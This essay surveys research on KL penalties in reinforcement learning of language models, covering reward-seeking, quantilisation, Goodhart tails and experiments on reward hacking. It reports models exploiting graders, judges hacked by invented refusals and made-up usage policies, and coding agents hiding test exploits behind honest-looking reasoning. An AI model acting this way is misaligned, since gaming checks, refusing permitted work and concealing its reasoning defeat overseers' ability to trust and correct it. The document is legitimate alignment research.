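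A commenter on Mallen's post doubted that the general goal is simpler. "I should seek X" is an extra item to store unless it reduces what else the model has to learn. If the goal's only consequence is "I should do well on evaluations", the model could store that conclusion directly, perhaps in a simpler form. The goal reduces what the model has to learn only if it also helps the model work out how to do well.

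This doubt applies even more to the aim of staying close to the reference model. That aim is short to state, but to act on it an agent has to know what the reference model would have written and how its own probabilities differ. The policy's inherited habits already contain much of this information. The penalty has the same form in every task, which should favour a general motive over a narrow one, but "write as usual" is equally general and needs no knowledge of training. The KL penalty therefore seems more likely to result in inherited habits than in an aim. The case for score-seeking is better, because what a grader rewards varies from task to task and an agent can often work it out from the task itself.

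### Tests that would separate the aims

We can't distinguish these possibilities from ordinary behaviour alone. When two correct answers have equal scores, π* keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, but so does a policy that has retained its earlier tendencies. A test needs cases in which the aims would lead to different choices.

One test uses pairs of answers like X and Y above. Researchers can measure each answer's score and its probability under the policy and the reference model, then select pairs with equal scores where the policy overproduces X, the answer more likely under the reference model. They would show the agent both answers and have it submit one. A score-seeker has no preference. An agent that likes answers the reference model is likely to produce submits X, and an agent with only inherited habits probably does too. If the penalty is in the reward,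 a reinforcement-seeker submits Y, as long as it can judge its own probabilities. An influence-seeker's choice depends on whether the pattern it wants to preserve contributes to X or to Y.

The choice between X and Y wouldn't distinguish a preference for the reference model's answers from habit, so other tests need to change what the agent believes about training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents that make opposite claims about what a grader rewards, and measuring how differently the copies then behave. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty.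 For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Putting the claim in the prompt would be easier, but Højmark and colleagues argue that the model may not believe a claim that is false and often implausible, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. They also compare the two copies with each other because the documents have side effects. For the earlier o3 checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more salient.

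The same method could test how a model responds to what it is told about β. One copy would be trained on documents stating that its training uses no KL penalty, and the other on documents stating that β is large. Both would then get tasks whose best-scoring answer is one the reference model would rarely write. To distinguish an agent that seeks episode reward from a reinforcement-seeker, the researchers would need two versions of the experiment. The documents would describe the penalty as subtracted from the reward in one version and as a separate loss in the other.

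Swapping the reference model would test whether an agent cares about the particular model it came from. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trainers can also use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference model, so a claim that they had changed it would be believable. One copy of the agent would learn that the new reference model writes very short answers, and another copy would learn that it writes long ones. Both lengths would earn the same score.

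| What guides the agent | Larger β, penalty in the reward | Larger β, penalty in the loss | Reference model swapped for a terse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | no change | no change | no change |
| Reward on the episode | more usual answers | no change | shorter answers if the penalty is in the reward |
| Reinforcement | more usual answers | more usual answers | shorter answers |
| Influence | more usual answers where an update may follow | same | shorter answers where an update may follow |
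| Inherited habits | no change | no change | no change |

These predictions assume that agents choose one answer at a time and believe the documents. Under the k3 loss, an agent that chose its whole policy based on the average multiplier would show no change, just like a score-seeker. For an influence-seeker, it also matters which model is the new reference. If it is a recent checkpoint that already has the pattern the agent wants to preserve, the penalty protects that pattern, and the agent has less reason to hide the pattern.

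An agent that wants to do what its developers intend might also shift towards more usual answers, because it could read about a large β and infer that they prefer such answers. Højmark and colleagues deal with the corresponding problem by setting the grader's preferences against those of users or developers. Here, the documents could say that the developers want original answers and that the penalty is large only because of an engineering constraint. An agent that followed its developers would then give more original answers, while a reinforcement-seeker would give less original ones.

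None of these tests cleanly separates a reinforcement-seeker from an influence-seeker, since both have reason to satisfy the penalty while they expect updates. Mallen's "honest tests" are better suited to telling them apart. Developers truthfully offer the agent control of its own training process in an isolated container and watch what it does. The agent knows that misbehaving could stop its developers from deploying it. In theory, an agent that cares only about current reward takes the maximum reward anyway, while an influence-seeker holds back to protect its future influence. Mallen warns that an agent may not believe the offer, especially if developers have trained against earlier results.

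If the container also included the penalty settings, the test could show whether an agent valued closeness to the reference model or only the adjusted reward that closeness affects. An agent that wanted a high adjusted reward could get one by changing β or replacing the reference model, without changing what it writes. A score-seeker would leave both settings alone and change the score. An agent that valued its resemblance to the original reference model would have no reason to make any of these changes.

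## How far a preference for the reference model would restrain an agent

Suppose that an agent did value closeness to its reference model, and would give up β points of score for each nat of KL divergence it avoided. It would then accept up to 1/β nats of divergence to gain one point. Lambert cites open-instruct, an open-source training library, as a current example of a fixed penalty, with β = 0.05. At that value, the agent would accept up to 20 nats for one point, and at InstructGPT's value of 0.02, up to 50.

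With an automatic checker that scores answers 0 or 1, a correct answer earns only one point more than a wrong one, so at β = 0.05 the agent would accept at most 20 nats of divergence for a higher score. A learned reward model has a wider scale, and an exploit worth five points would justify 100 nats. Open-instruct applies its penalty in the loss, so the rate of 1/β nats per point holds only for an agent that cares about the divergence itself, not for one that cares about how individual answers are reinforced.

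### What 20 nats can change

A log-ratio of 20 nats means an answer is 485 million times as likely as under the reference model. How much a reader would notice depends on where in the answer the change falls.

| Where the 20 nats fall | What changes |
|---|---|
| One token | A token that the reference model writes once in 485 million cases becomes certain |
| Three tokens | Three tokens that it writes about once in 800 cases each become certain |
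| 1,000 choices between two equally likely tokens | Each choice moves from 50:50 to 60:40 |

A divergence of 20 nats spread over a thousand tokens might amount to a slight shift in style. The same 20 nats concentrated in three tokens are enough to begin a sentence about editing the tests instead of fixing the program, and everything after those tokens can be exactly what the reference model would write next. In a thousand-token answer, the average divergence is 0.02 nats per token in both cases, so a chart of the per-token average wouldn't distinguish them.

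Evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often changes a language model's predictions at only a few tokens. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. Next-token probabilities were nearly the same as the original model's at more than 98% of positions in one version, and at more than 83% in the other, which was trained without a KL penalty. The differences were largest near the beginning of an answer, where the model chooses its approach.

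Meng and colleagues let the original model write answers, but replaced its token with one from the first trained version wherever the two disagreed strongly. Fewer than 40 replacements per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 8% to about 25%, matching the trained version. A model could need equally few changed tokens to carry out an unwanted plan.

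### The likeness to quantilisation

The argument that a KL penalty restrains an agent draws on quantilisation, a proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser takes a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one, and sorts the actions by expected utility. It then picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best one.

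A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% of a trusted distribution, ranked by utility, makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times as great, even if the utility function ignores that harm. If the quantiliser samples from the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. For example, if people cause some disaster in one decision in a million, a quantiliser that imitates the top 1% of their decisions causes it in at most one in ten thousand. Taylor proved that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm.

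A KL penalty gives a similar limit. If scores run from 0 to 1, the optimal policy can make an answer at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. The last column below applies this limit to a disaster that the reference model would cause once in a trillion answers.

| β | Largest rise in an answer's probability | Quantiliser with the same limit | Greatest chance of the disaster |
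|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | top 37% | 3 in a trillion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | top 0.0045% | 1 in 45 million |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | top 0.0000002% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ times | almost always the best action | no useful limit |

Halving β squares the limit on how much more likely the agent can make a behaviour than the reference model does. An agent with β = 1 would cautiously imitate its reference model, while one with β = 0.02 would be close to an ordinary maximiser. So at commonly used values, the analogy with quantilisation gives little reassurance, except about behaviour that the reference model would almost never produce.

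MIRI also notes that quantilisers depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution and do poorly in repeated games. Choosing each of ten successive actions from the top 10% can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The same problem arises if a trainer scores each answer separately. At β = 0.05, an agent could justify drifting 20 nats from the reference model on every answer, so it could drift 1,000 nats over a project that took fifty answers.

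### Very high scores at almost no divergence

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any action can become, whereas the KL divergence is an average. A policy with a small average can still behave very differently from the reference model on rare occasions. This matters particularly when a trainer caps the total divergence instead of penalising it. Within a limit of 20 nats, a policy could take an action 74% of the time that the reference model takes once in a trillion times. A quantiliser with the same divergence could take it at most once in 2,000 times.

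With a penalty, the agent benefits from departing from the reference model only if its score rises by more than the penalty. The limits in the table above hold only because scores there cannot exceed 1. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study scores with no upper limit. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases, and light-tailed otherwise.

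For example, suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of writing an answer that scores above t, which is a heavy tail. The policy writes such answers a fraction 10/t of the time and otherwise copies the reference model. This raises the average score by at least about 10 points for any large t. The last column shows the divergence for a light tail, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ instead.

| Score t | How often the policy writes such answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
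|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, a more extreme answer gives the same gain in average score with less divergence from the reference model. In the bottom row, 999,999 answers in a million come from the reference model, so the average quality is no better than before. Even at β = 1, an agent that valued closeness to the reference model would lose almost nothing by choosing this policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an average score as high as you like with a divergence as small as you like.

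With the light tail, a policy must diverge from the reference model by at least about 7.6 nats to gain 10 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light tails in general, limiting the divergence also limits the average score, and that the gain approaches zero as the divergence does. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first point of gain requires half a nat of divergence and the tenth adds 9.5. An agent with β = 0.05 would stop at a gain of 20 points, where the divergence rises by 20 nats per point.

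Even when error is light-tailed, a higher score doesn't guarantee higher quality. Kwa and colleagues show that true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They think independence probably fails in practice. If, for example, large errors occur only among answers of middling quality, selecting very strongly for the score selects those middling answers.

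To see which case real reward models resemble, they sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model used as the reference gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain about 0.02 points of reward. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.67 points, which would easily deter an agent from using it.

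The search couldn't cover every text, and the result concerns two reward models of modest size. Other sources of reward may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would prevent unlimited scores, but the agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

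Training might not find a harmful policy with low divergence, even if one exists. Updates reinforce only answers that the policy samples, and an answer with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would never appear. But an agent that could work out such an answer in advance wouldn't need to find it by chance.

### A reference model that only predicts a trusted agent

Quantilisation assumes that the starting distribution is safe. The reference model for a language model is usually a predictor of human text, perhaps with further training, and a predictor can assign probability to things that the people it imitates would never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent could exploit this.

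A policy with low KL divergence from a good predictor can still have high divergence from what the predictor imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action and a predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The prediction is nearly perfect, since the person's divergence from the predictor is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the predictor has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it takes the action one time in a hundred and the person never does.

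The gap is largest in unfamiliar situations. A careful predictor has little evidence there about what the person would do, so it must spread its probability over many possibilities. Cohen and colleagues model an ideal predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person's behaviour, with each extra bit of program length halving a hypothesis's initial weight. Their proof then has four steps:

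1. For each hypothesis, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
2. The twin's program is longer by a fixed number of bits, Δ, which covers a description of the event, the agent's goal and a search procedure.
3. Because the event has never happened, no past observation counts against the twin. It therefore keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
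4. Once the event happens, an agent can behave as the twins predict. The switch costs at most about 0.69Δ nats in total, however long the agent continues.

More training data doesn't remove the problem, because the proof requires only an event that is simple to describe and hasn't occurred yet. The simplest such event becomes more complex as data accumulates, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

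The theorem sets an upper bound on the KL divergence that the switch adds, and that bound may be more than one good answer would justify. One point of reward justifies about 29 bits at β = 0.05 and about 72 bits at β = 0.02, or nine characters of ordinary text. A search procedure takes far more code than that. But the switch adds this divergence only once, and Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's whole life as a single episode. An agent that expected an extra point every day for a year could justify 7,300 nats at β = 0.05, which is over 10,000 bits.

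Cohen and colleagues also tested a practical version by training an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The agent's reward for each student reply was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply was.

They first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised the coefficient enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they built a policy that could not exceed a set total divergence over the whole conversation, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

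With 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several silences, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

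Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000) has a teacher who stays silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." So the agents probably differed more from humans than from the model that predicts human behaviour. GPT-3.5 rated Mixtral's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

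The experiment supports the claim that a predictor can easily be switched into simple, unhuman behaviour. It doesn't show that the best strategies for an arbitrary reward are simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Only a few runs succeeded, and the reference model was a raw predictor. If the reference model had already been trained to be a helpful teacher, the KL penalty for silence might be much larger.

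Their remedy is a reference model that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and assigns the leftover probability to asking a human for help. If the true description of the trusted person is among those hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this model is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference model for a large model. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a different approach, in which the agent believes that very large negative rewards are possible. This gives it a reason to avoid novel schemes after a long run of high rewards.

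Keeping an agent very close to the reference model also limits what it can achieve. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected on the forum LessWrong that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. You might happily reward a cure for malaria even if you would never have taken the steps towards it.

### Sentences and plans

Another LessWrong commenter, replying to the post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suspected that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It would prevent gibberish but do little to regulate long-term plans or preferences, so a model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion was to exploit the reward.

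In principle, the penalty covers plans too, because choosing a plan that the reference model would rarely choose adds to the log-ratio. The prices, however, are very different:

| Departure from the reference model | Divergence | Cost at β = 0.05 | Cost at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens of gibberish, 5 nats each | 500 nats | 25 points | 10 points |
| A plan the reference model chooses once in 1,000 answers | 6.9 nats | 0.35 points | 0.14 points |
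| A plan it chooses once in a million answers | 13.8 nats | 0.69 points | 0.28 points |

The KL penalty for gibberish grows with every token, while the penalty for a plan falls mainly where the agent commits to it. Once the text contains the decision, a good reference model assigns high probability to the steps that follow, as Mixtral came to do with silence. The penalty depends on how often the reference model would carry out the plan in any wording, so the agent can also pick the most natural wording. If the plan turns a failing answer into a passing one, the one-point gain is enough to offset the penalty for either plan in the table. The commenter's suspicion is therefore right about most plans at common values of β, although the penalty would deter a plan that the reference model almost never chose.

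A commenter on Cohen and colleagues' paper proposed penalising text that looks abnormal "at any 'scale'", from single tokens to a high-level summary. Summaries can't diverge more than the full texts do, because discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. A second penalty on summaries could still help by penalising an unusual plan more than unusual wording. With a coefficient of 1 on summaries, a plan that the reference model chose once in a million answers would lower the agent's reward by 13.8 points if the summary always revealed it. The trainer would need a reliable way to summarise what an answer does, and the agent would have an incentive to write answers whose summaries looked ordinary.

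## Experiments that vary the penalty and the bonus

The limits in the previous section assume that training reaches the policy that maximises its objective. To see what happens in practice, researchers train the same model several times, changing only the KL penalty's coefficient β, estimator or placement.

### Placement and estimator

*A Comedy of Estimators* analyzes the estimators' gradients and also makes such a comparison. Shah and colleagues trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They sampled five answers to each problem, scored each answer 0 or 1 with a checker, and used the average score of the other four answers as its baseline. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for each version of the penalty.

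| Version | Average gradient | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable | stable |
| k3 in the loss | that of the opposite divergence | stable | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at large β | unstable except at β = 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | full or partial collapse at every β | full or partial collapse at every β |

The paper is inconsistent about which values of β were unstable for Qwen with k1 in the loss. A figure caption lists 0.1 and 1, but the main text lists 0.3 and 1, and later describes the runs at 0.05 and 0.1 as stable and similar to training without a penalty. The caption is probably wrong, since the text is consistent and instability at 0.1 but not at 0.3 would be odd.

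The instability of k1 in the loss must come from noise, since its average effect is zero. With scores of 0 and 1, a correct answer might have an advantage of 0.5. At β = 1 the estimator turns this into a multiplier of −0.5, so the update makes the correct answer less likely. The estimator's effects cancel over many samples, but a single batch has only a limited number. When Shah and colleagues made four updates from each batch instead of one, every Qwen run with k1 in the loss collapsed. After the first update, the answers no longer come from the current policy, so the effects no longer cancel even on average.

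Between the two stable versions, training with k1 in the reward led to higher scores than training with k3 in the loss. The table shows the relative gains. The tests outside the training domain were college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A relative gain of 19.06% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 60%. Qwen gained more outside mathematics and Llama gained more within it, so these results don't show that a correct gradient helps mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

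The same β also restrains the policy differently under k1 and k3, because k3's push against a favoured answer levels off and k1's doesn't. A comparison at the same β therefore can't separate the effect of the gradient's correctness from the effect of its strength. Another experiment partly addresses this by putting each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for either one. At β = 0.1, after 150 steps, both of these versions beat k3 in the loss alone, as did k1 in the reward alone. k1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions.

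Performance fell as β rose in both stable versions. The study is therefore better evidence about how to apply a penalty than about whether to apply one when each batch comes from the current policy.

The case for a penalty was stronger in asynchronous training, where some machines generate answers while others update the model. This saves time, but the answers come from older copies of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with a large delay between generation and update. Training was unstable without a penalty. A penalty with β of only 0.005 stabilised it when k1 was in the reward or k3 was in the loss, but not in the other two versions. Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward again gave the better models. None of the four versions has a correct gradient when the answers are this old, so the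 derivation can't explain the ranking here. Regularly resetting the reference model can also close the gap between training with and without a penalty, according to earlier work that the paper cites.

### Whether a penalty prevents reward hacking

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting errors in the score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller reward models to those labels. They then trained policies against a smaller model and scored the policies' answers with the gold model to see whether quality had improved. Many later studies copied this design.

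Without a penalty, the gold score followed a simple curve as the policy moved away from its starting point:

```
gold score = d × (a − b × log d),   where d = √KL
```

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve rises, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising.

Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not change this curve. A run with a penalty settled at some distance from the starting model, and its gold score there matched that of an unpenalised run as it passed the same distance. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The penalty did raise the smaller model's score at a given distance, but not the gold model's, so the extra points reflected the smaller model's errors. Gao and colleagues therefore set β to zero in all their other runs.

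They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also say they don't know why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Their comparison with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, also shows that KL divergence is a poor measure of how strong the optimisation is. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning needs far more for the same improvement.

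Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the test with newer models. They fitted a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the fitted judge, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed that the policy hacked the fitted judge to a similar degree at every value of β.

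The penalty's placement may help explain this. Liu, Yu and colleagues used GRPO, with the penalty in the loss and advantages divided by their standard deviation, so a typical advantage was about 1 in size. If they used the usual k3 estimator, a β of 0.1 could subtract at most 0.1 from the multiplier of a token that the policy had come to favour, so an exploit with a typical advantage would still gain probability.

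The most elaborate exploit in the study appeared in runs without a KL penalty. Models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. One such model scored about 90% on a creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues varied β only for the judge that didn't reason, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have prevented this exploit.

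*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests whether policies exploit loopholes in simulated rule systems. A rubric gives points for gains and deducts points for outcomes such as an account suspension. KL penalties and entropy bonuses changed the search for loopholes only marginally. Making the deductions up to twenty times larger had a similar result, as the policy moved to loopholes that satisfied the new rules.

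### A case where the penalty helped

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and replaced the usual checker with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge, which was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

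| Training | 0.5B model, rule-based checker | 1.5B model, rule-based checker | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the 1.5B model ended up far worse than it began, even though the judge's scores had risen. A KL penalty largely prevented this collapse. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies exploit the judge by using excess brackets and invented HTML tags. With the rule-based checker, which was much harder to exploit, the penalty didn't help and left the 0.5B model about eight points worse. The 0.5B figures are averages over three random seeds, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report such averages for the 1.5B runs, including the most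 dramatic one.

The type of exploit may explain much of the difference from the studies in which the penalty did little. Brackets and invented tags, like gibberish, add to the penalty with every token, whereas a loophole that the policy can describe in ordinary sentences adds much less. Differences in β, judges and training length could also have contributed.

In a second set of experiments, on general instructions from AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues used success rate during training to choose when to stop each run, and searched for the best strength of each regulariser. For a three-billion-parameter model, GPT-4.1 Nano rated the trained model's answers above reference answers 44.2% of the time without regularisation and 52.8% of the time with a KL penalty. So the penalty helped even when the unpenalised run could also be stopped early. This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result,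 which compared policies at equal KL divergence.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested resetting the reference model on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. Resets should act like a smaller β, but no fixed β matched their results. A one-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for one trained with a fixed reference model. For the largest Qwen model they tried, resets made almost no difference. The policy a real run reaches therefore depends on the path training takes, as well as on the formula for π*.

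Gradient regularisation, the strongest method in the table, uses no reference model. It penalises the size of the policy gradient, which steers training towards regions where small parameter changes barely affect the score. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks in the score are more likely to be errors. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and they accept that the method could favour a wide region of wrong scores. Still, their results show that hacking can be reduced without rewarding closeness to an earlier model.

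### When the reference model already hacks

If a checker gives honest solutions and hacks the same score, π* keeps the reference model's ratio between them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this effect in one setting, where training without the penalty reduced the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points from the base model's level and reached an accuracy of 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 eliminated that reduction and lowered accuracy to 0.821, averaged over ten seeds.

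In other settings, training alone increased the share of hacks, by as much as 66 percentage points in one series of GRPO runs. A penalty that pulled the model back towards the base model's mixture would be desirable in those settings. *Wrong the Same Way* concludes that the penalty helps only when the base model's mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

### Coding environments with known exploits

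A penalty can also change how a model hacks without changing whether it does. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined this in *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), using coding tasks with three known exploits. The problems were so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them honestly. The prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests and meeting a small requirement about the format of the reasoning.

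The models learned to hack with or without a KL penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the institute's earlier replication of an Anthropic study, had similarly found consistent hacking across a range of models and training settings.

Unfaithful reasoning, where the text a model writes before its answer doesn't match what it then does, was more common with the penalty. Without the penalty, Olmo-3-32b, an open model, tended to write about the exploit and then use it. With β at 0.02, it tended to write as though it were solving the problem honestly and then submit the exploit. The difference appeared in all three seeds. In the single seed with Qwen-2.5-32b, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

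UK AISI's explanation is that these exploits are easy enough to carry out without written reasoning. The text about the exploit then earns no extra reward, but it differs from what the reference model would write, so the penalty makes it less likely. The submitted code also differs from the reference model's, but the model would lose the reward by changing it.

| Change to the training | Result |
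|---|---|
| KL penalty on all tokens | consistently more unfaithful reasoning |
| KL penalty on the code only | unfaithful reasoning falls to about 50% |
| KL penalty on all tokens, plus a deduction of 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning | nearly all reasoning is faithful |

For comparison, a successful hack earned 4 points. The middle row supports the explanation, because removing the penalty from the reasoning text roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Half the reasoning was still unfaithful, which suggests that something else also contributes. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss, but a term that small can still determine what a model writes when two texts earn the same reward.

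The evidence is limited because the same three exploits worked on every problem and a language model judged whether the reasoning was faithful. The researchers call the work preliminary. Harder exploits might require written reasoning, and then the reward would reinforce text about the exploit and could outweigh the penalty. However, the researchers found that three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could almost always find the exploits in several existing test environments without reasoning about them first.

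Models that openly described their hacks in their reasoning behaved badly about three times as often on separate tests of misalignment as those that didn't, possibly because a model that reasons explicitly about breaking the rules learns something more general than one that has memorised a trick. A trainer who removes the penalty to keep the reasoning readable might therefore end up with a model that is easier to monitor but more misaligned.

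A reinforcement-seeker trained with this penalty would have an incentive to leave the exploit out of its reasoning, since the usual text gets the same score with a lower penalty. A score-seeker wouldn't care which text it wrote. But the gradient alone would also produce this result, because it makes text about the exploit less likely, token by token, whether or not the model has any view about its reference model.

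### Entropy collapse and large vocabularies

Entropy collapse is a steep fall in the policy's entropy during training, until it gives nearly the same answer every time and learning stalls.

Whether entropy rises or falls depends on which answers have the high scores. In a simple model where each update shifts the log-probabilities in proportion to the advantages, apart from a common adjustment that keeps the total at 1, the change in entropy is:

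```
change in entropy = −(step size) × covariance of log π and the advantage
```

When the likely answers have the high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the three-answer example without a penalty, the best answer is rare at first, so the covariance on the first step is −0.39 and entropy rises. Once the policy writes C 70% of the time, the covariance is +0.46 and entropy falls. A language model that already prefers the correct method starts with a positive covariance, so its entropy falls from the start.

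An entropy bonus opposes the fall, but it doesn't distinguish useful variety from nonsense. Suppose that two tokens are sensible at some point in an answer and another 50,000 are not:

| Change to the next-token distribution | Gain in entropy |
|---|---|
| Two sensible tokens move from 80:20 to 50:50 | 0.19 nats |
| At 50:50, 1% of the probability moves to the 50,000 other tokens | 0.16 nats |

The entropy bonus rewards leaking 1% of the probability to nonsense tokens almost as much as splitting the probability evenly between the two sensible options. If this leak occurred at every position, a thousand-token answer would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no nonsense.

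At the optimum under an entropy bonus, a nonsense token that lowers the score by one point is exp(1/α) times less likely than a sensible token. For 50,000 such tokens to have a combined probability below 1% of one sensible token's, α must be below about 0.065, and long answers require it to be smaller still. A bonus that small may do little to keep the sensible options balanced when one has a slightly better score. With a KL penalty, the reference model's low probability for nonsense tokens keeps them unlikely, so the entropy bonus inside the penalty causes much less of this problem.

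This calculation fits the varied gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got from an entropy bonus, and it may help explain why Magistral's developers found that the bonus's effect depended so much on the dataset. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* found that entropy regularisation made only a marginal difference to hacking. That is unsurprising, since an entropy bonus can keep several loopholes in use as easily as several honest strategies.

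### Staying close without a penalty

A policy can stay near its starting model even when nothing in the objective rewards it for doing so. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and also trained a robot-control model. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested how much earlier ability each had lost.

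The models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than the others at the same performance on the new task. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model had forgotten, regardless of training method.

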